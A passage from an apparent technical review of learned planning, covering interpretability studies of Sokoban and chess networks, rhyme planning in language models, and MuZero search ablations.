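Forgetting the puzzle is unlikely to explain the Sokoban results, because those networks receive the board again in every layer at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues still found a slight drop beyond 16 thinking steps. On one larger level from another collection, their network succeeded with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more. The network had to move at every step in training, so it had no practice with long waits, and its memory may drift into states from which it plays badly. This would happen to both a learned planner and a learned pattern-recogniser,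 so a decline at large k doesn't help distinguish them.

Taufeeque and colleagues modified their network to accept boards larger than those it had trained on, and it solved one of these only after 128 thinking steps. On a family of long zig-zag boards, it solved every size up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, no matter how much thinking time it had. A fully general search should have solved larger boards with extra time, so the network's procedure evidently has a limited reach, either because it fails to keep track of long routes or because the modified network reads its memory less reliably on large boards.

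### Language models and the length of reasoning

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the Sokoban results with how language models improve when prompted to reason step by step. The comparison is loose, because a language model that reasons in writing adds text to its own input, which it can use like scratch paper. For example, a model multiplying two numbers can write down each partial result and read it back later, which helps even if the model never predicts what an action will lead to.

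Experiments that force a model to reason for longer have the same ambiguity. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues did this by suppressing the marker that ends a model's reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Even a much larger gain would show only that the model benefits from more work, not what kind of work it does.

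Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are a closer equivalent of thinking steps because they give the model more computation before it answers without letting it write notes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found no real gain over answering immediately. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could use dots to solve problems they otherwise failed, but only after training designed to teach them how. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent large models do better at mathematics without written reasoning if the prompt includes filler or repeats the problem. The benefit from repetition suggests that a second reading can help, which makes the repeated-perception explanation much more plausible here than in Sokoban.

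Filler also provides a different kind of computation from extra ticks. Each tick in a recurrent network continues from the result of the last one, so ten ticks can carry out ten dependent stages. A transformer processes every filler token through the same fixed number of layers, and because the experimenter chose the tokens in advance, they can't pass on new results as text. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent stages. It might help a model compare more first moves, but unlike written reasoning, it can't let the model look one move further with each added token.

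Several language models also became less accurate as they reasoned for longer on tasks that Gema and colleagues built in 2025, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. A plausible reason is that a model that keeps writing eventually writes about the irrelevant details, and that text is then part of its input when it answers. If so, the cause differs from that of overthinking in recurrent networks, where nothing new enters the input.

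Written reasoning has the advantage that researchers can read and change it. If a model writes that pushing a box left would seal the corridor, an experimenter can edit the sentence to say that the corridor would stay open and see whether the model now pushes left. This is the altered-prediction test applied to text. Lanham and colleagues did something similar by inserting mistakes into models' reasoning, and found that how often the final answer changed varied widely from task to task. When the answer doesn't change, the edited reasoning has no effect on it.

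### Controls

A gain from thinking steps is much stronger evidence of decision-time planning if the experiment rules out the simpler explanations. The following controls would rule out most of them.

| Control | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Freeze all parameters and stored values during the wait | Background planning, as in Dyna |
| Show a blank or unrelated board during the wait, then the real one | A memory that only needs to warm up, or behaviour that depends on elapsed time |
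| Vary the depth of foresight a level needs, but not its size or appearance | Settling and repeated perception |
| Count newly failed levels as well as newly solved ones | Random reshuffling of borderline results |
| Choose the number of thinking steps before seeing the results | A gain that comes from picking the best of several attempts |
| Run a known planner and a known reactive policy of similar strength | A test that is too easy or too hard to show a difference |

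The fifth control matters for the larger collections of levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues tried seven numbers of thinking steps, from 2 to 128, and reported the best result for each collection. In one collection of 52 levels, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5%, or four more levels. In another, of 155 levels, the best result, at 64 steps, was one more level solved. One would expect small gains like these from picking the best of seven settings, even if thinking steps did nothing useful on average.

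The corridor levels already nearly meet the third control and are the best behavioural evidence that the Sokoban networks look ahead. But a network that used dead-end filling instead would pass all six controls, because dead-end filling depends on the current board and takes longer on longer corridors. To rule it out, researchers have to find out what the network computes while it waits.

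## What has been found inside trained networks

Look-ahead and dead-end filling can produce the same scores, as can a policy trained by a planner and one that learned by trial and error, though the computations inside the networks may differ. Researchers can examine these computations because they can record and change every number in an artificial network while it runs.

### Probes and interventions

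A network turns its input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations. It scores each possible answer by multiplying the activations by learned weights and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict an agent's later actions, the activations contain information about those actions.

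Even when a probe can predict a network's future outputs, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information a probe can decode from its activations. Researchers change some activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. They can set activations to zero (ablation), add a vector that stands for a concept (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If the activations represent a predicted consequence, changing them applies the altered-prediction test to a network that has no separate model.

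### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban network that learned without a model over 250 million steps. Its memory has the same 8×8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. They trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode, not from the current board.

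The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for the square in question, so they have 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Bush and colleagues also trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself. This baseline matters because a powerful enough probe could compute a good route from the board alone. The probes that read the memory did far better than those that read the board. Giving them a 3×3 patch of squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its information about a square at that square's position in memory.

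They then watched the decoded arrows change as the network ran. Chains of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first chain followed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, and a longer one replaced it. In another, the network changed which target a box was heading for. The arrows also formed routes in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared.

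These are selected examples. In a more systematic test of 1,000 episodes, the network had to wait for five steps (15 ticks), and the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. This measures whether the network had settled on what it was going to do, but not whether the plan was good.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

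| Layer changed | Agent rerouted | Same, random vectors | Box rerouted | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied greatly between sets, so the comparison is rough for boxes in the first layer but clear in the third. Bush and colleagues kept adding the "never" vectors throughout the episode but stopped adding the direction once the agent had acted on it, so the network had to produce most of the long route itself.

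### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed how a network of the same design, the one from the 2024 study of thinking steps, produces such arrows. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They inspected all the channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. A high value in a path channel might mean that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

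The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Some of these extend a plan. In a simplified version, suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fifth:

1. Kernels that read the board activate the "push right" channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
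2. Plan extension kernels spread the activity by a square, forwards from 1 to 2 and backwards from 4 to 3. The two chains now meet.
3. Negative values at the target stop the chain from running past it.
4. If there is a wall on square 3, the negative value there spreads back along the chain to square 1, and the network drops the idea of pushing right.
5. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

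Other kernels make a chain turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to turn a chain only when it can't continue straight.

Step 4 closely resembles dead-end filling, but the network is cancelling hypothetical pushes, and its extension kernels encode where each push would move the box. The thinking-time tests could not exclude dead-end filling as an explanation, and it is partly right, as one component of a procedure that also predicts the effects of actions.

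Bush and colleagues' arrows often didn't show which of several paths came first. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network partly tracks this order with separate short-term and long-term channels. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, then passes it to the short-term channel.

To test their classification, they erased what certain channels had carried over from earlier computation, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They also edited channels to change the network's next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for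 the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for vectors taken from probes. They concluded that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The low figure for the agent channels is partly due to the test, since those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points. They also used their understanding of these mechanisms to improve the original network by hand. It was trained on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied its extension kernels by 1.4, which makes long chains more stable.

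The network usually picks a short route because a short chain connects the box and the target sooner, not because it adds up rewards as the look-ahead agent in the Left/Right task does. Every step in Sokoban has a small penalty, but the path channels don't record it. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited the network's reliance on which chain connects first to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

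They argue that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. The evidence that it searches is very good, but the claim that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker because it rests on an analogy between the path channels and action values.

### Leela's future moves

Leela Chess Zero normally searches before it moves, but its policy network can also choose a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer version that had learned from searches run with an earlier Leela network. The 15-layer network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

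*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests Leela Chess Zero's network on positions meant to be hard to judge at a glance. From 900,000 puzzles, the paper keeps about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White's knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The paper counts each side's move separately, so this is a three-move sequence. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 while choosing the knight's move.

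For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed, that changed Leela's choice a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this on the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

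The network must also get this information to the first move. Transformers move information between positions with components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often links the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This usually had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

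Another intervention came closer to altering a predicted consequence. Some attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from reading that move's destination square. In the example, this should stop the network from detecting that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

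A probe on the chess network Leela identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The 92% figure is high partly because the test used only puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but it provides little evidence about quiet ones. The selection also favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures on the square of the first move. Such captures occurred in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without them. Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and reported that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead and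 considers alternative lines, though this varied greatly between positions.

Leela was trained by a search, but its training target contains no later moves. If the network looks ahead, it must therefore have developed its own way of doing so rather than inheriting it from the search, presumably because this helped it predict which first move the search would favour.

### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

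In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles in which the same network's look-ahead seems to work but it still plays the wrong move. They read out the move that each layer would choose if the later layers did nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the network finally chose a different, usually quieter, move. The solutions to about 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice.

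Repeating Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles the network failed to solve gave similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Probes could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one case, removing a single link in layer 12 reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the prediction influenced the output even though the network would not have played the winning move either way.

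Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. It also improved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of puzzles, so the steering was not just fitted to the failures. The training target does not explain the failures, because a search on these positions put an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the winning move.

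These puzzles complicate a yes-or-no definition of planning. On the strict reading, a system plans if its predictions help determine its action. Here the network's predictions had a small influence on its move, but a habit outweighed them. The network can be described as looking ahead in these positions, but it would be a mistake to attribute the wrong move to its look-ahead.

### Words that a language model prepares

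A language model's actions are the words, or parts of words, it writes. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier text that leads up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar test, in which changing the representation of a future word must also change the words before it.

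Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, consistently chose "an" when it should have. The smallest two always chose "a". They found features, patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that represented accounting before the article appeared. When they switched these features off, the models chose "an" less often. When they made the features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, the model chose "an" much more often.

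The planned word "accountant" seems to work largely through other features that choose the article, rather than by favouring "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" feature while keeping the other features frozen, the effect became much weaker. Even so, this is planning over a very short distance.

Rhyming couplets require looking ahead to the end of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. After a line that ended in "grab it", it described hunger as "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

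Later studies disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a steering vector at one position near the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme of the second, along with the words leading up to it. For example, a line that would have ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They call this kind of planning universal. Hanna and Ameisen, however, found that Qwen-3 models often identify the rhyme early but rarely plan far ahead for it.

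Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, offer an explanation for part of the disagreement. They trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. Then they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in the other models, where replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

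So the information was present at the line break, but most of the models didn't use it. Attention at the line break may pick up the sound of the preceding word as a by-product, and the models could then attend to the rhyme word itself when they need it.

This also affects how much Maar and colleagues' results show. They steered at whichever position worked best, and changing the activations at the rhyme word is rather like changing the word itself, so even a model that ignored the rhyme until the last moment would end its line differently. The evidence of preparation is in the changes to the middle of the line. To measure these, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. A first line about night may lead to a second line about light without any plan,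 so the lines they steered from the same starting point are a better control.

### Agents in an open-ended environment

Evidence from larger environments is much less direct. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained model-free recurrent agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid where an agent sees only a 9×11 window and must find food and water and avoid predators. In arenas they had never visited, the agents explored in widening loops and then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. An agent without memory did much worse.

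Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from its internal state, and describe the agents' behaviour as planning-like. That description is reasonable, but decoding a future position isn't evidence of planning. An agent walking steadily towards a remembered lake has a predictable position ten steps from now, and its internal state must contain something about its heading. To measure how far ahead the agents planned, the researchers used decoding and changed the training objective. Neither method shows whether an agent would change course if someone edited its internal representation of the place it expects to reach.

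### Training history and look-ahead

The cases so far fill all four combinations of training with or without a planner and acting with or without look-ahead.

| | Looks ahead when it acts | Does not look ahead when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a planner | Leela's policy network. Fairly firm for difficult puzzles, open for ordinary positions. | Dyna-Q after training. Certain, because its code only looks up values. Dreamer's policy is a likely case among neural networks. |
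| Trained without a planner | The Sokoban networks. Firm, with interventions and a mechanism that recurs in five networks, but mostly for one game. | Q-learning with a table. Certain for the same reason as Dyna-Q. Llama-3.1-70B at the line break of a couplet is a tentative case. |

Knowing how a policy was trained is therefore not enough to tell whether it looks ahead. The table can't show whether training with a planner makes look-ahead more likely, because the cases also differ in task, size and design. A fair comparison would require training two copies of the same chess network, one on search results and the other on game outcomes, and then repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on both.

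The right-hand column is certain only for lookup tables. It is hard to show that a neural network doesn't look ahead, because a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. Dreamer's program runs no simulations when it acts, but its policy network might still predict something internally. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared DreamerV3, which earned high rewards despite its model's poor predictions, with LeWM, which learns only to predict and chooses actions by searching with its model. LeWM could not do well with predictions this poor. This suggests that Dreamer's policy doesn't need accurate long predictions from its explicit model, but it doesn't show what the policy network computes.

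### A consulted model or a forecast of the agent's own behaviour

Most of these probes decode what the agent is going to do. That could be a forecast of its own behaviour, which isn't necessarily a model of the environment. Suppose a network in the Left/Right task encodes "Left, then on to X". If it chose Left from a learned habit and the rest merely follows from that choice, it didn't use a model to choose.

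Editing a network's activations doesn't completely settle whether it is consulting a model. If someone edits the intended route to "Right, then on to Y" and the network goes Right, the edit may only have changed an intention. In the look-ahead agent, one can change only the model's predictions and leave the intended route alone, and the agent then works out a new route. Evidence of this second kind is needed to distinguish consulting a model from merely carrying out a plan.

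A forecast of an agent's own behaviour predicts only that it will go Left, while a model can also predict what would happen if it went Right. The Sokoban network represents some of these alternatives. It sometimes represents two routes at once before one suppresses the other, and it drops routes that run into walls. Its extension kernels predict where a box will be after a push in each direction, including pushes that the agent never makes. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels components of a transition model. They predict positions but not rewards, and they are specific to the movements of one game. The textbook definition of a model includes rewards, so the network has only half a model, which it uses to choose actions.

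The evidence that Leela uses a model is less complete. The heads that follow rook or knight moves seem to work out what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet, which goes beyond a forecast. But the squares of the opponent's reply weren't unusually important, even though looking ahead in chess requires predicting replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the replies in their puzzles were mostly obvious. If Cruz is right that the network considers several lines, that also favours a model, since the network can play only one of those lines.

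When a language model writes a poem, forecasting its own output is almost the same as modeling its environment. The next state is just the text so far plus one more word, so the only thing to predict is which words it will write later. If it uses that forecast to choose the words in between, the forecast is as much of an environment model as the task requires. When it writes to a person or runs a program, the consequences also include a reply that it didn't write.

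## What planning at decision time adds to a trained policy

Researchers can measure what decision-time planning adds to a trained policy by comparing the agent's score with search on and off. The difference is the benefit of planning that training did not build into the policy. A difference of zero wouldn't show that the policy itself plans, since a perfect lookup table would also gain nothing from search.

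MuZero suits this test well because the same search trains its policy and later chooses its moves.

### How MuZero searches

MuZero's network has three parts. An encoder turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value. The program can follow an imagined sequence of actions by applying the dynamics function repeatedly.

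Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from its current hidden state, moving down the tree by picking the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return of earlier simulations through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. π(a | s) is the probability the stored policy gives the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total number of tries for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the program adds the predicted state to the tree and uses its predicted value instead of playing on to the end of the game.

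Suppose in S the program has run eight simulations on Left, which returned 0.6 on average, and one on Right, which returned 0.5. If the stored policy gives Left 90%, the scores are 0.98 for Left and 0.69 for Right, so the next simulation goes Left again. If the stored policy gives each action 50%, the scores are 0.81 for Left and 1.44 for Right, so the next simulation goes Right. The stored policy therefore strongly influences which futures the program examines.

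MuZero trains its network by taking a stretch of real experience and applying the dynamics function to the actions it took. It then adjusts all three parts of the network so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted action probabilities match the share of search visits each action received, and the predicted values match the rewards that followed plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The training doesn't require a hidden state to resemble what the agent will see next. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the right values, whatever else it leaves out.

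### Removing the search one use at a time

Hamrick and colleagues removed MuZero's search from each of its uses separately and tested the results on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, three simulated bodies to control, Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Variant | Search used for training targets | Search used to act during training | Search used to act at test time | Median score |
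|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step deep | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One step deep | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Each of the two training uses adds about 20 points to the One-Step variant, and together they add about 44. Searching at test time adds another 10. These are medians over 80 runs on very different tasks, so the differences only roughly measure what each use contributes. Test-time search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright and gets a reward only when it succeeds. The Data variant did best in Minipacman and the Atari game Hero.

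About 90% of MuZero's advantage over an untrained network remains once the search is removed, and decision-time planning during training is responsible for part of that. In the Data variant, the program searches from its current state to choose its current move, which is decision-time planning. The benefit outlasts the move because better moves give the stored policy better experience to learn from. The results therefore separate lasting benefits from immediate ones, but they don't show that background planning is responsible for most of the advantage.

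The 10 points also probably understate what search could add to a weaker policy, because Hamrick and colleagues added test-time search only to a policy that had already learned from search in both ways, which left less to gain. But some of the 10 points may come from acting less randomly rather than from better predictions. Acting less randomly can raise a score even if the search never changes which move looks best. MuZero chooses its move by raising the proportions from the search to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. With T at 0.5, proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. An agent that samples directly from a stored policy with the original proportions plays its most likely move only 60% of the time.

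### Deeper search and unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the maximum search depth during training, then had the trained policy act without search. A depth of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Unlimited depth helped in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go but hurt in Minipacman. More simulations per move generally strengthened the policy, but in many tasks too many made it worse.

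At test time, extra search helped even less. Across the seven tasks other than Go, the full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points more than the same agent without search. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the search budget from the usual 50 or fewer simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below the full MuZero's. They suggest that errors in the learned model build up as the search goes deeper.

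One test of this explanation replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so that every predicted state was correct. The median gain over the full MuZero was only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator contained information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Model error therefore explains why long searches do harm, but removing it did not make them very useful.

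The value function was part of the remaining problem. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that examined every action in turn and ignored the stored policy, performance dropped drastically, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, this search did much worse than playing from the stored policy with no search. The value function had learned from moves the policy actually made, so its estimates were unreliable for the unusual moves that an exhaustive search also considers. If one of those estimates was much too high, the search chose that move.

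Planning should help most in unfamiliar situations, where a stored policy has no practice. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations and did much worse with more. Search with the simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Even so, scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes.

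Hamrick and colleagues find the role of search in new mazes puzzling. If the stored policy and values don't carry over to a new maze, the search performs poorly even with a perfect model. If they do carry over, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model. This puzzle arises only when the search is too short to reach the end of the episode. A search that runs to the end doesn't need stored values, but in most of these tasks it would take far too much computation.

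### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, looked at the model itself. They trained MuZero on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, on Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave for the same sequence:

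error = | Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ |

Here rₖ is the real reward at step k, r̂ₖ is the predicted one, and γ is the discount factor.

The model was accurate for one or two steps but less accurate over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. He and colleagues then ranked every possible short action sequence by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents reached later, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

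A search can improve a policy only if the model correctly predicts that a different action is better, and the model is least reliable about behaviour the agent hasn't tried. Suppose the practised agent in the Left/Right task always goes Left and uses a network as its model. The network's predictions for Left will be good because the agent keeps testing them against real outcomes. Its prediction for Right may be almost arbitrary, but the search needs that prediction to be accurate to discover that Y now gives a reward of 20.

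To measure what the model contributes on its own, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated each leaf of the tree with random play inside the model. In some tests they also replaced the stored policy with one that gives every action the same probability. Without the value network or the stored policy, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the stored policy but no value network, the search improved on that policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a search with the true model. In Breakout it did no better than the stored policy alone.

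The stored policy helps partly by keeping the search away from places where the model is wrong. In Cart Pole, simulations guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. But staying close to the stored policy also makes the search unlikely to find anything very different from it.

A true model made a large difference in He and colleagues' Cart Pole and Lunar Lander experiments but added only about 2 points in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments. The results are compatible because only He and colleagues removed the value network, which made their search depend heavily on the model. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, the stored values and policy limited the search more than the model did.

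He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies. If so, MuZero's success is weaker evidence for the benefits of look-ahead than it seems. But MuZero, when it searched using its value network, beat its trained policy alone by a substantial margin throughout training in all three tasks. Search therefore improved on the policy, though much of the improvement may have come from the learned values.

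### One round of improvement or many

MuZero shows what search adds within one system. Alver and Precup (2022) asked more generally whether decision-time or background planning gives better behaviour. They treat simple decision-time planning as one round of policy iteration, and background planning as value iteration run to convergence.

Suppose the rat in the two-turn maze starts by turning at random. The rewards are 0 and 4 on the left and 2 and 3 on the right. One round of improvement compares the average rewards of the two sides, so the rat turns right and then picks the 3. With more rounds, it finds the 4.

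Suppose the reward in the box with the 4 has dropped to 1, but the rat's model still has it as 4. The fully improved policy goes left for the 4 and gets 1. The policy from a single round still turns right and gets 3, because the outdated 4 was only one of two numbers in an average.

Alver and Precup's 2022 propositions compare a policy fully improved in the model with one from a single round of improvement. If the model ranks the two policies in the right order, the fully improved one does at least as well in the real environment. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the single-round policy does at least as well. A very inaccurate model can therefore still favour full optimisation, as long as its errors don't make the worse policy look better. For example, a model that doubles every reward still ranks all policies correctly.

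In that paper, background planning did better than decision-time planning when both methods were in their simple, table-based versions. In the 2024 version, now called *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, Alver and Precup found that the two performed about equally well. The decision-time method simulates 50 episodes from the current state before each choice, while Dyna-Q, the background method, makes 100 simulated updates after each real step. In a small gridworld, their performance was similar both on the original task and after the goal moved and the agents trained again.

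This follows from a new proposition that both agents end up with policies that are optimal in the real environment once both models are value-equivalent. The proposition doesn't cover how fast the agents get there or how much they compute. It also holds only if the policy inside the simulated episodes improves as the agent learns. With a fixed random policy there, a single round would still leave the rat with 3.

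With neural networks, decision-time planning did at least as well as background planning in both versions of the paper. The 2024 version compares two agents with the same networks and training. One searches before each action and trains its value network only on real experience. The other, a deep version of Dyna-Q, chooses actions directly from its value network and trains it on real and simulated experience. The searching agent matched or beat deep Dyna-Q in four gridworlds, even after deep Dyna-Q's model was good enough for optimal planning.

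Alver and Precup's explanation is that early models produce bad experience, which can do lasting damage to a value network trained on it. Searching with the same bad model harms only one choice, because the agent then discards the search results. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments, but they measured only performance, and other differences in how the two agents learn could contribute.

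They also trained both agents on grids with randomly placed lava and tested them on rearranged grids with more or less lava. The searching agent did significantly better at every density. However, deep Dyna-Q was already behind on the training grids, so the gap on the new ones doesn't measure only what search adds in unfamiliar places. The result is more favourable to search than Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman tests, perhaps because moving around a static grid is much easier to model than avoiding ghosts.

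### A perfect model with too few good candidates

*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which studies control from camera images, reaches a conclusion similar to Hamrick and colleagues'. It starts with a planner that has a learned world model but no stored policy. Like PlaNet, the planner searches over action sequences. It tries 300 in each of 30 rounds per plan and ranks them by how close they end to the goal image in its encoder's representation.

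Gao and colleagues then replaced the model's predictions with the true behaviour of the environment and left everything else alone.

| Task | Learned model | True dynamics | Learned model with stored guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: go through a doorway to a goal | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube: push a block to a target | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Even with the true dynamics, the planner failed in 87 of 600 Two-Room episodes. Gao and colleagues checked the action sequences it was sampling at two points, and in 86 of the failures, none of the sequences at either point would have reached the goal. When the sample did contain successful sequences, the planner almost always ranked one of them first.

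The stored guidance in the last column comes from demonstrations. The planner looks up the demonstration whose start and goal are most like the current ones and begins sampling around its actions. A second network scores how well an action sequence fits the start and goal. This gives the planner something like MuZero's stored policy, although part of the gain comes from demonstrations that the plain planner doesn't use. The gain was small on a third task (2.8 points) and close to zero on a fourth (0.7 points).

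Gao and colleagues tested true dynamics on only two tasks with one search budget, and a larger budget might have found more solutions. But 9,000 sequences per plan is already a lot for a robot that has to act in real time. The stored guidance let the planner do much better with the same number.

### Choosing among a robot's candidate actions

Another way to combine the two is to have a trained policy propose several actions and use predictions to pick one. The world action models in newer robot systems make this easy because they generate an action sequence together with images of its predicted outcome. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether those predictions help a simulated kitchen robot choose better actions.

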